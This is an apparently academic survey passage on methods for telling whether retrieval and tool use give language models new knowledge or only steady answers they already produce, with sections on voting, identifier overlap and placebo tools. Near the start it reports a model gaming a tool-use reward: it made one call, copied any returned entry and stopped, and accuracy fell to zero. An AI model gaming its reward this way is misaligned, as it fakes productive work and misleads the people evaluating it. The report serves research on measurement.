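Sun and Kazakov also tried to identify which answers came from the tool. They call a right answer "correct via tool" if it contains, word for word, at least one entry that the tool returned, and "correct via memory" if the model used the tool but the answer contains no returned entry. On the full test of 3,531 questions, self-distill answered 40.0% correctly, but only 5.8% of all questions (205) were correct via tool. R-stepwise had 1,136 answers that were correct via memory and one that was correct via tool.

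The labels describe the transcript but don't establish the cause. A model may already know the answer a lookup returns, and a lookup may help without returning the answer.

Training on a reward built from the same overlap made the weakness obvious. A quarter of the reward was the share of calls that returned an entry appearing in the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. Another quarter depended on the right answer, and half on using a variety of commands. Over 250 training steps, the number of answers labelled correct via tool rose from 133 to 338, but the number labelled correct via memory fell from 1,218 to 1,054. The model gained only 41 correct answers overall, so most of the apparent growth in tool use was a change in how answers were labelled.

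Within the next 50 steps, accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero, and calls per question fell from three to one. All four training runs collapsed this way. Sun and Kazakov suggest that the model had learned to make one call, copy any entry from the result and stop. Every call then counts as productive, although the answer is usually wrong. In three further runs, they withheld this part of the reward unless the model made at least two different calls that returned something. None of these runs had collapsed when they ended at 300 to 400 steps, which supports the explanation.

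Sun and Kazakov also used a version of the question-level test, dividing the 3,531 questions by whether the original Qwen model had answered them correctly at least once in ten attempts.

| Result | Original model succeeded at least once (975 questions) | Original model never succeeded (2,556 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| R-stepwise, correct | 69.6% | 18.3% |
| Self-distill, correct | 74.4% | 26.9% |
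| Self-distill, correct via tool | 10.1% | 4.2% |

R-stepwise made no real use of its tool, yet it answered about 467 of the questions that the original model had failed ten times, so those failures didn't show that the original model lacked the answers. Ten attempts may have been too few, and the model may have had some answers but not given them in the exact form the test required.

R-stepwise is a better baseline than the original model because it went through similar training but answers from memory. Self-distill answered about 266 more questions correctly than R-stepwise, and about 220 of those were in the group the original model never solved. If the two versions recall facts about equally well, this suggests that most of the gain was supply. Of self-distill's 205 answers labelled correct via tool, 98 were to questions the original model could sometimes answer, so nearly half may be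 cases of stabilisation.

### Majority voting as a control

Retrieval also adds computation, so a fair comparison gives the model without retrieval a similar amount, for example by taking a majority vote over many of its answers. If the vote scores as well as retrieval, steadier answers are enough to explain retrieval's gain.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, with 40 samples, it raised the model PaLM-540B's score on a set of school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. A vote with too few samples is a weak control. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over three answers lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reliable gains usually took 10 to 40 samples.

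*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with retrieval for Llama 3.1 8B. The retrieval system searched public datasets of the kind developers use for training. In one condition, it also used a reranker, a second model that sorts the retrieved documents by relevance.

| Test | Baseline | Voting | Retrieval | Retrieval with reranker | Reranker and voting |
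|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.6 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 81.0 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 48.7 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 64.3 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 30.6 | 31.4 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.5 | – | 65.7 | 74.0 | – |

Voting alone raised the score by 3.7 points on MMLU, where retrieval added 5.0, and by 7.2 points on MATH-500, where retrieval added 8.0. Steadier answers could therefore explain most of retrieval's gain on those two tests, but not on SimpleQA, where retrieval raised the score from 1.5% to at least 65.7% and Fang and colleagues say that voting does not help.

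The last column complicates this conclusion, because voting added 3.3 points on MMLU and 7.5 on MATH-500 when the model already had reranked documents, about as much as it added to the baseline. If retrieval had steadied the same answers as voting, voting should have had little left to improve. Retrieval probably corrected answers to different questions, either by supplying new knowledge or by overturning wrong answers that would have won the vote. When voting and retrieval score equally, steadier answers could therefore explain retrieval's gain, but researchers have to compare which questions each method corrected to see whether they do.

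If majority voting over repeated samples scores lower than retrieval, that doesn't prove retrieval supplied new knowledge. The model may already produce the correct answer in some samples, but voting won't select it when a wrong answer is more common. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models. Voting made a correct result less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved a great deal.

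In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models. On average across the models, the majority answer was right on 22.0% of questions, but at least one sampled answer was right on 44.3%. A tool could therefore double the majority vote's score on those questions without giving the models any answer they had not already produced.

### When no sample is correct

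Researchers can never show by sampling that a model's chance of giving an answer is exactly zero. If the chance is p on each attempt, the model will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a question in all 16 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of answering correctly is about 17%. The limit is roughly 3/n after n failures, so it falls to 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts about 44% of the time. Many questions with a score of 0 out of 16 may therefore be cases where retrieval steadies an answer the model could already produce.

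*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) measures how common this is for reasoning problems. The researchers selected problems that a model had never solved in an earlier round of sampling. When they drew 128 new answers to each one, the model solved about 19.5% of the problems. A study that assumed the model could solve none of them would have credited a tool with solutions the model could already produce.

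### When guessing is enough

Guessing causes the opposite error. A model that picks at random among four options will choose the right one at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.75^16, or 99%. The gap at pass@16 will therefore be close to zero whatever the tool contributes, and a tool that supplies knowledge will appear only to stabilise the model's answers. *INFUSER* (2026) left purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

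The same thing can happen without a list of options if there are few plausible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested a set of probability problems that had only 30 distinct answers between them. Given 8,192 attempts, the original model solved every problem.

Multiple-choice scores can be roughly corrected for guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple model in which the test-taker knows a share K of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. With four options, accuracy is then K + (1 − K)/4. Under this assumption, Qwen2.5-7B's score of 34.2% on GPQA corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, even though its pass@16 would be 99%. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem on questions that require a written answer from a large range of possibilities.

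### When the baseline is unfair

A model set up to use a tool may perform badly when researchers take the tool away. Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that compare two things, with instructions that described a search tool. When they allowed no searches, it answered only 6% of the questions correctly in 64 attempts. Naming one of the two things each time would probably have scored much higher, so the 6% is unlikely to measure Qwen's knowledge.

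Fine-tuning on 200 example transcripts raised the figure without search to 67%. The test questions were not in the training set, so the training had probably taught the model to give an answer in the right form. At k = 64, the gap between searching and not searching fell from 76 points to 18 after fine-tuning. On questions that required two searches in sequence, the gap was still 53 points. To avoid making the no-search baseline artificially weak, researchers should write separate instructions for it and check how many attempts contain an answer at all.

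Sun and Kazakov's 12-point gain may be too large for a similar reason. Without its tool, self-distill answered 26.4% of the 200 questions correctly on an average attempt. R-stepwise, which relied almost entirely on memory, scored 32.5% on the full test. Self-distill scored 7.5 points higher than R-stepwise on that test.

The runs with and without retrieval also need to use the same amount of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared models with thinking on and off. Thinking improved pass@k on both sets of factual questions for all three models, and the gap often widened as k grew towards 100. For Qwen3-32B on one set, pass@k nearly doubled. In a test of retrieval, the same curves would suggest that the tool had supplied new knowledge, but these models received no outside information. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped Gemini-3-Pro most with obscure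 facts, which a search tool also seems most likely to supply. If a model thinks before answering only when it has the tool, a gap that persists as k grows could come from the thinking alone.

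## What does it show if a retrieved identifier already appears in the baseline output?

Pass@k shows whether a model can produce a complete correct answer without retrieval. But some answers, such as database queries and mathematical proofs, have many parts, and the model may lack only one or two. Researchers can check each part separately, and identifiers are the easiest to check. An identifier is a string that names exactly one thing, such as a database accession number, a function name or the catalogue number of a security flaw.

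Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, asked GPT-4o to translate questions into SPARQL queries for Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Wikidata gives each entity and relation a code, such as Q937 for the entity Albert Einstein and P26 for the relation "spouse". Without retrieval, GPT-4o wrote the correct query for only 2.8% of the questions, and its exact-match score was 50% on relation codes but 7% on entity codes. With retrieval, it wrote the correct query for 27.2% of the questions, and its scores rose to 66% on relation codes and 82% on entity codes. GPT-4o therefore lacked mainly the entity codes, which the scores for whole queries don't show.

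If the model also writes a retrieved identifier without the tool, that suggests retrieval is steadying what the model already says. An identifier that appears only with the tool suggests that retrieval is supplying new knowledge.

### Why identifiers suit this test

An exact text match is enough to check whether an identifier appears in an answer. A model can word an ordinary fact in many ways, so checking for one requires a rule about which wordings count. In *The Copy Ceiling*, for example, O'Hare (2026) checked whether models' answers contained the names of technical concepts, and counted a name as present if the answer contained 80% of its longer words.

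Many identifiers are also hard to guess. *MetaBench* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that KEGG, a database of genes and chemical compounds, lists more than 18,000 compounds under codes such as C13691. A model that guessed a code at random 16 times would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. Names of functions and lemmas (proved results that other proofs can use) are easier to guess because they often describe their content. For example, `mul_assoc` names the rule that multiplication is associative.

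Finally, software can log every identifier a tool returns and search thousands of answers for it automatically.

The same properties limit what the test can show. A model may know a great deal about Einstein without knowing that his code is Q937. A tool that supplies such codes gives the model something it lacked, but not necessarily new facts about the things the codes identify.

### How to run the check

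1. Log every identifier that the tool returns for each question.
2. Keep the identifiers that the model used in a correct answer. Store each one together with its question, and call this collection U.
3. Remove the tool and sample n answers to each question. Pool all the identifiers in them, from right and wrong answers alike, again with their questions. This collection is B.
4. Convert aliases to a single form, so that an old code and its replacement count as the same identifier.
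5. Remove any identifier that the prompt already contains.
6. Compute the novelty share, which is the fraction of U that never occurs in B:

novelty share = |U not in B| / |U|

7. Sort the remaining identifiers by how many of the n baseline outputs contain them.

B includes wrong answers because a model that writes a lemma's name in a failed proof can still produce the name. Step 5 matters because prompts often contain identifiers. One question in *MetaBench* asks for the KEGG code of HMDB0010090, which is itself a code from another database, and a model can repeat HMDB0010090 without having learned it. In O'Hare's test, 35 of the 1,136 target names already appeared in the questions. Worked examples in a prompt can also supply identifiers. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o 25 worked examples, which may have helped it with common relation codes.

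Researchers should report the size of U as well as the novelty share, because a novelty share based on a handful of identifiers could not explain a large gain. A tool can raise a score even when the model barely uses what it returns. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems that build a library of lemmas or functions for later use, and found that the systems almost never reused these directly.

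Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, made the central comparison, of U with B, for lemma names. The rest of the procedure follows from the definitions of supply and stabilisation, not from an established protocol. Unlike Sun and Kazakov's "correct via tool" label, the procedure takes the baseline into account.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model correctly uses 450 retrieved identifiers, and that 380 of them occur in at least one of 16 baseline outputs to the same question. The other 70 never occur, so the novelty share is 70/450, or 15.6%. Suppose also that the identifiers have the following baseline frequencies:

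| Baseline outputs containing the identifier | Number of identifiers |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 1 of 16 | 40 |
| 2 of 16 | 40 |
| 4 of 16 | 100 |
| 8 of 16 | 100 |
| All 16 | 100 |

The model already writes 100 of these identifiers in every baseline output, so retrieval could at most confirm them. It could do more to stabilise the 80 that appear in only one or two outputs.

The novelty share depends on the number of baseline outputs. If an identifier occurs in c of the 16 outputs, the chance that a random choice of m outputs misses it is C(16 − c, m) / C(16, m), the same calculation as for pass@k. Applying this to the table gives an average novelty share of 59% with one baseline output, 34% with four and 23% with eight. A researcher who sampled the baseline only once would conclude that the tool had supplied most of the identifiers.

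The share would probably continue to fall after 16 outputs. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and the statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator based on how many species turned up exactly once and exactly twice. Here both numbers are 40, and the estimate is:

(15/16) × 40² / (2 × 40) ≈ 19

The model would therefore probably write at least 19 or so of the 70 missing identifiers eventually without the tool. Removing them lowers the novelty share to about 11%. The true share could be smaller still, because Chao's formula gives a lower bound on what the survey missed.

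Some matches are coincidences. The Wikidata code P31, which means "instance of", appears in a large share of queries, so finding it in the baseline is weak evidence that the model knew how to answer a particular question. To measure chance overlap, researchers can look for each retrieved identifier in 16 baseline outputs for a different question of the same type.

Suppose they find 10% of the identifiers there. If the model recalls a share s of the identifiers because of the question, and the rest match by chance 10% of the time, the expected overlap is s + 0.1(1 − s). Setting this equal to the observed overlap of 84.4% gives:

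s = (0.844 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.827

The share of identifiers that the model does not recall in response to the question then rises from 15.6% to 17.3%. The model can still write the coincidental ones, so the tool did not supply those codes, but it may have indicated that they belonged in the answer.

### When the baseline contains the identifier

A match can mislead because the model may attach the right code to the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues asked 11 models for the KEGG code of HMDB0004148. The answer is C13691, but the models returned other codes, such as C00092 and C02500. If C00092 were the answer to another question in the test, a pool of identifiers from all the questions would count it as already in the baseline output, even if the model never returned it for that question. Storing each identifier with its question prevents this error, but a long answer could still list ten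 codes beside the wrong names, so researchers also need to check that each code is paired with the right name.

A model may also be able to name something but lack the details on the retrieved page. *GPBam* (2026) tests models on German public law exams, which require essays that cite legal provisions. Seven models scored an average of 4.0 points higher when they received the text of the right provisions, but a list of the same provisions without the text did not help. A model could therefore cite the right article in every baseline answer, giving a novelty share of zero, and still get new information from the article's text.

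The details matter for code too. In *NovelAPIBench*, the model solved 25.6% of the tasks when it retrieved only surface information about unfamiliar software interfaces, and 44.8% when it retrieved only examples of the interfaces in use. A check that covers only function names would miss whatever the examples contributed. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding other exact strings to U, such as the names of a function's arguments or the wording of a legal test.

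### When the baseline lacks the identifier

As with complete answers, an identifier that is missing from 16 outputs may still appear in the next few. The model may also have written a different identifier that works equally well. Lu and colleagues note that names and codes for metabolites, the small molecules involved in metabolism, do not correspond one to one. A compound can have several synonyms, and its salts or mirror-image forms may have their own entries. Databases also change, so a model may give a code that was correct when its training data was collected. Converting aliases handles simple replacements, but an expert may have to decide whether two related entries are interchangeable.

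The baseline may also lack an identifier because the model was not asked for one. A model with a Wikidata search tool may copy codes from the results into its answer, while the same model without the tool may write "Albert Einstein". The baseline prompt should therefore include an instruction to give identifiers in the same format.

Even if the model could not have produced an identifier without retrieval, it may not have needed that identifier. Two proofs of the same theorem can use different lemmas, so a model that finds an unfamiliar lemma by searching might have been able to prove the theorem with a familiar one instead.

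### Lemma names in mathematical proofs

Chung and colleagues' study illustrates several of these problems. They worked with Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After its developers trained it on about 1.8 million mathematical examples, the model had almost entirely lost the ability to use tools. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 examples of searching Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved results. On ProofNet, a set of 186 problems, the original model solved 40 within 32 attempts, and the fine-tuned model solved 48 with the search tool.

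They then collected every lemma name the original model had written in any attempt at any of the problems, including failed attempts, and called this pool the model's generative support. Successful proofs by the fine-tuned model used retrieved lemmas 790 times, and 359 of those uses (45%) involved names outside the pool. For two other versions, fine-tuned on 1,000 and 18,000 examples, the shares were 50% and 48%.

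The names inside the pool were mostly basic rules such as `mul_assoc`. Those outside it were more specialised, such as `FiniteField.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`, the library's name for Wilson's theorem. Chung and colleagues conclude that retrieval reinforced what the model could already do in the basic cases and supplied new knowledge in the specialised ones.

The difference between the two groups of names supports this interpretation, and pooling across all the problems made it harder for a name to count as new. But the comparison shows only that the model had not written the library's name for Wilson's theorem, and it may still have known the theorem. The percentage also depends on how often each lemma was used. The 790 uses involved 149 different lemmas, and 63 of those (42%) were outside the pool.

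The larger problem is that a proof can use a new lemma without needing it. The fine-tuned model solved 48 problems, 36 of them with a proof containing at least one lemma from outside the pool, but the original model had solved 40. If the fine-tuned model also solved all 40 of those, then the original had solved at least 28 of the 36 without the lemma. Chung and colleagues describe retrieval as rescuing proofs that would otherwise fail, but this can be true of only a minority of the 36 unless the fine-tuned model failed on many problems that the original solved.

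Results on MiniF2F, a set of 244 problems that is easier for this model, support the same conclusion. Proofs for 78.5% of the solved problems used a retrieved lemma, but the number solved fell from 205 to 200. In *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, Ammanamanchi similarly concluded from 100 Lean problems that richer retrieval mostly changed what the models looked up and cited, and did not automatically make them better at proving theorems.

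The fine-tuning probably increased the use of retrieved lemmas. Chung and colleagues kept only training examples whose final proof used a lemma from the search results, and favoured those that used several. The model may have learned to include retrieved lemmas whether or not it needed them. It may also have learned some lemma names from the examples, in which case the original model is the wrong baseline. The fine-tuned model without its search tool would be a better one, provided it still makes a proper attempt at each proof.

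Researchers can get closer to measuring what the tool contributed by computing a second novelty share for only the questions that the model never answers correctly without the tool. A new identifier in one of those answers is stronger evidence that the tool supplied new knowledge, because no baseline run produced a correct answer by other means.

### Which codes models already know

The result of the overlap check depends heavily on how often a model saw the identifiers in training. *MetaBench* is close to one extreme, since none of its 25 models scored above 0.87% on the identifier test without search. The test has 1,000 items, most of which ask a model to convert a metabolite's name or code into the code that another database uses. Lu and colleagues gave five of the models web search, and their scores rose to between 20.3% and 40.9%.

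GPT-5 scored highest with search, at 40.9%, compared with 0.47% without it. The score without search gives only an upper limit on how often the right code would appear in repeated baseline outputs. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, at most k × p of the questions can, on average, have a correct answer within k attempts. For GPT-5 and 16 attempts, the limit is 16 × 0.47%, or 7.5%. More than four-fifths of its 40-point gain must then come from questions it would not have answered correctly in 16 attempts under the same settings. Lu and colleagues turned thinking off and kept the temperature at 0.1, so a baseline with thinking or more varied sampling might do better.

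They suggest that the baseline is low because metabolite codes rarely appear in training text, often only in supplementary tables, and because models process a code such as HMDB0004148 in fragments. Larger models did hardly any better. With search, even GPT-5 still failed on 59% of the items.

Models know some other biomedical codes better. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) studied two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies with a code for each term. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers signs of disease, and its code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. The part of the Gene Ontology (GO) they used covers cell components. Hier and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the codes of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms, and it gave the right code for 8.8% of the HPO terms and 17.8% of the GO terms. Llama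 3.1 405B scored 9.3% and 16.7%.

The averages combine codes that many researchers use with codes that hardly anyone uses. About 40% of the HPO terms had never been used to describe a disease in the reference database, and 54% of the GO terms had never been used to describe a protein. The models linked only 0.3% of these unused HPO terms and 0.4% of the unused GO terms to the right codes. This implies that they correctly linked roughly 15% of the HPO terms and 39% of the GO terms that were in use.

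Among the nine predictors in a statistical model, the strongest included measures of how often a term or its code appeared in databases and articles. The length of the term and its place in the hierarchy mattered much less. HPO codes that begin with three zeros were also easier for the models, perhaps because of how the models split the digits into tokens. Hier and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they used published articles and databases as a proxy for exposure. Still, the pattern held for both models and both ontologies.

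Popular Wikidata codes are close to the other extreme. In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could match names and codes for 200 very common entities. GPT-4 succeeded on 29 of the 39 most popular entities (74%), 78 of the other 161 (48%), and 81 of 100 common relations. The same search tool could therefore have a low novelty share on questions about famous people and a high one on questions about obscure molecules. These studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may know more codes.

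A model may recognise a code that it can't produce. Ranaldi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Wikidata queries under three conditions. When the prompt contained the necessary codes and their names, GPT-4 scored 62.7 out of 100. With the codes alone it scored 58.0, and with neither it scored 25.1. The small loss from removing the names suggests that GPT-4 often recognised the codes. But entity codes begin with Q and relation codes with P, so if a question needs only one of each, a model can put them in the right places without recognising either.

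### Replacing real codes with invented ones

Another way to separate memory from retrieval is to give the model identifiers it can't have memorised. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, testing 11 open models on questions about Wikidata from the widely used QALD-9-plus set.

The researchers tested each model under three conditions. For the question "Who developed Skype?", the first prompt contained only the question and instructions. The second added the correct Wikidata codes, `wd:Q40984` for Skype and `wdt:P178` for "developer". The third, masked prompt replaced these with random numbers, so that `kg:6211` was Skype and `kg:1548` was "developer". After the model wrote its query, the researchers changed the masks back into the real codes and ran the query.

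For four of the models, the table shows the share of questions each answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the number of correct answers, is the percentage of the gain from real codes that remained when the codes were masked.

| Model | Nothing supplied | Real codes | Masked codes | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 89% |
| Mistral-Large | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 73% |
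| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 85% |
| Mistral-Small | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 62% |

The model cannot recall that `kg:6211` means Skype, so it has to take that information from the prompt. The masked condition measures how well the model can use supplied identifiers without help from memory. Qwen achieved most of its gain in this condition. Real Wikidata codes added a further 0.06 for Qwen and 0.15 for Mistral-Large, possibly because the models were familiar with Wikidata.

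But masking did more than replace codes the model might have memorised. It also removed the mention of Wikidata from the prompt, which could have helped the model write queries in the usual form. And the masks looked the same for entities and relations, whereas the original codes start with Q for entities and P for relations. Either change could lower a model's score even if it had memorised no codes.

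Masking did not completely exclude memory either. The models sometimes wrote real Wikidata codes even though the prompt contained only invented ones. Gashkov and colleagues report this error with a frequency of 0.32 for both Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral-Large, and reasonably take it as evidence of memorisation. If some of these queries still ran correctly once the other codes were restored, memory would also have contributed to the masked scores. The masked prompt also keeps names such as Skype, so the model can draw on what it knows about them. Renaming every person, company and place as well would prevent this.

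The result was very different on MCWQ, a less widely used set of Wikidata questions, many of which combine several conditions. With real codes, Qwen 2.5 72B answered 24 of 155 questions correctly. With masked codes, no model answered more than two. Gashkov and colleagues attribute the low scores on MCWQ to the models not having memorised it. That could explain why scores were lower than on QALD-9-plus, but not why masking removed almost the entire gain. One possible reason is that identical-looking masks are harder to put in the right places in a complicated query.

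The supplied codes came from the correct query for each question, so they also indicated which entities and relations to use. Some of the gain may come from this selection. A prompt that listed only the names of those entities and relations would help separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the codes, because a model that had already learned the codes could fill them in.

Success with masked codes shows that the model could use identifiers from the prompt, but the baseline is still needed to judge whether it had to be given the real ones. Qwen answered 1.3% of the questions correctly with nothing supplied, so 16 attempts could reach at most about 20% of them, far fewer than it answered with real codes. Mistral-Large answered 6.4% correctly, and for 16 attempts the same calculation sets no useful limit. Its queries ran for 447 of the 471 questions but returned the right answer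 for only 30, which suggests that it knew the query language but often chose the wrong codes. Only repeated sampling would show how many of the right codes it sometimes writes without being given them.

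## What happens when the tool's content is emptied, scrambled or replaced?

Giving a model a tool can change its accuracy for reasons other than the information the tool returns. The tool's instructions make the prompt longer, the model has to write its requests in a set format, and it often takes several turns before it answers. To isolate the effect of the information, researchers can use a placebo tool, which has the same interface as the real one but returns empty, irrelevant or shuffled output.

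If a model does better with the real tool than with the placebo, the content made a difference, but the model may already have known it. Suppose the model in the Pennington example answers 2018 in 40% of its attempts with an empty search engine and in 90% with a working one. The page it found helped, but only by stabilising an answer it already gave. To test for stabilisation, researchers need to replace the page with text the model could have written itself.

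### Splitting a gain into steps

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, split the effect of a tool into steps by testing each model under four conditions:

1. The model reasons step by step without a tool.
2. It still has no tool, but has to follow the prompt format for tool calls.
3. It can call the tool, but the reply is a stub with no useful content.
4. It has the working tool.

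Each step is the change in accuracy from one condition to the next, so the steps add up to the total:

accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = format effect + calling effect + content effect

The models had a calculator for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, they could also search and read sentences and compare values. Each problem came in five versions, four of them with sentences added to distract the model. The prompt contained the same source text in all four conditions, so the HotpotQA tools could help a model find or process facts but not add new ones.

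The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last column, the tool simply returned the correct final answer, a control known as an oracle.

| Test and model | No tool | Format only | Empty tool | Working tool | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 84.8 | 30.6 | 52.1 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | 78.6 | 50.9 | 75.8 | 93.4 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | 86.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 | 82.2 |
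| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.8 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 72.3 | 93.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 90.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 91.7 |

For GPT-4.1-mini on the maths problems, the format effect was −4.0 points, the calling effect −37.9 and the content effect +27.8, for a total of −14.1. Comparing only the working calculator with the empty one would show a gain of 27.8 points, even though the model did better with no calculator. The distracting sentences do not explain this, because the model also did better without the calculator on the unaltered problems, scoring 93.2% without it and 75.4% with it.

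Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure a "tool-use tax". The steps always add up, but their sizes depend on the choice of placebo. A model that relies on a calculator that returns nothing useful may give up or base its answer on the stub. The 37.9-point loss therefore probably includes harm from the useless output as well as from the tool-calling procedure, and part of the 27.8-point gain just reverses the harm from the useless output.

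The individual problems support this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini failed 780 maths problems with the empty calculator but solved them with the working one, and it solved 744 of these (95%) with no tool. On HotpotQA, it solved 32 of the 57 such questions (56%) with no tool. It might solve some of the others without a tool on another attempt.

GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.5 points lower with the calculator than without it, even when the calculator returned the correct answer to each maths problem. Changing how a model used the calculator could raise its score without changing what the calculator returned. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when a model should keep working instead of submitting its answer. On a held-out set of the maths problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%.

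### Irrelevant and shuffled text

A placebo of irrelevant text makes the tool appear to work, unlike an empty reply, but the result still depends on what the prompt tells the model to do with the text. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects, with 147 runs in each condition. The model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs with no context and 77.6% with three retrieved passages. With three true but off-topic passages, the figure was 0%, because the model replied in every run that it did not have enough information.

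The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without context, but declined to answer when the search missed the relevant passage. In the run without context, the prompt instead told the model to use its own knowledge, and Fasolino cautions that the conditions are not strictly matched. Still, comparing clean retrieval with the off-topic placebo would attribute all 77.6 points to retrieval, although the model already knew most of the answers. An irrelevant-text placebo is informative about a model's knowledge only if the prompt allows the model to use that knowledge.

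Researchers also need to log what the tool returned. In Fasolino's main experiment, software altered facts in the retrieved passages. In runs where the rule for changing numbers was supposed to alter all three passages, it did so only 6% of the time, because many passages contained no suitable number. An earlier version of the study had a worse problem. Its baseline passages were supposed to be unaltered, but a formula that could never return zero caused one to be changed. In the corrected experiment, 0.4% of previously correct answers became wrong when no passage changed, compared with 72.0% when all three did.

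In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions in every condition and changed only the tool's replies, which contained the real evidence, no evidence, or paragraphs from the wrong pages. The models could search, look up details and answer, with a limit of eight steps. The HotpotQA scores below are F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for FEVER, a fact-checking test, are percentages of correct verdicts.

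| Test and model | Real evidence | No evidence | Shuffled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

How much retrieval appears to help depends greatly on the placebo. GPT-4o scored 13.1 points higher with real evidence than with no evidence, but 63.0 points higher than with shuffled evidence. The larger gap mostly reflects the harm from shuffling. With shuffled evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out. Its score of 2.8 in that condition is therefore a very poor measure of what it knew.

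More realistic errors did similar damage. When every search returned pages that were related to the question but lacked the needed evidence, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, well below its score with no evidence. Deleting the supporting documents from a search agent's index could cause the same problem, because the search may return the nearest wrong pages. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1. A placebo that affects every search is therefore a much harsher test than one bad result.

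### Random examples in patent writing

Irrelevant text does less harm when the model does not depend on it for the answer. In *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection*, Leo, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this with patent claims, which define what a patent protects. When an examiner rejects a claim, the applicant can amend it, and companies sell systems that retrieve past amendments as examples. Leo and colleagues asked whether these examples help a model address the examiner's objection or just make it write more stock patent phrases, which they call prior injection.

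The researchers tested four models on 100 real cases, running each case three times per condition. In one condition, the prompt included three past amendments chosen at random. In another, the three examples matched the case's legal grounds and the type of wording being challenged. The researchers compared both with a condition without examples.

Neither random nor matched examples made much difference. Without examples, the models used between 3.1 and 4.0 stock phrases per 1,000 characters. Random examples changed this rate by between −0.16 and +0.20, and matched examples by between −0.27 and +0.06. None of these changes was statistically significant. The examples also had almost no effect on whether the models edited the parts of the claim that the examiner had rejected. Searching for examples by similar meaning instead of by legal features did not help either.

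No model fell into the prior-injection category, which required both kinds of example to add more than 0.2 stock phrases. Leo and colleagues decided to require both after seeing the results, but the effects were so small that any other verdict would be hard to defend. Their pilot, with ten results per condition, would have led them to a different verdict. In it, random examples appeared to add 0.84 stock phrases for GPT-5.4, but with 300 results the change was −0.12.

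The study is weak evidence about retrieval in general. Every prompt already contained the examiner's reasons and the earlier patents that the examiner cited, so the models had most of what they needed before retrieval. If a placebo performs as well as real retrieval on this task, that may mean only that past amendments were the wrong thing to retrieve.

### Passages the model writes itself

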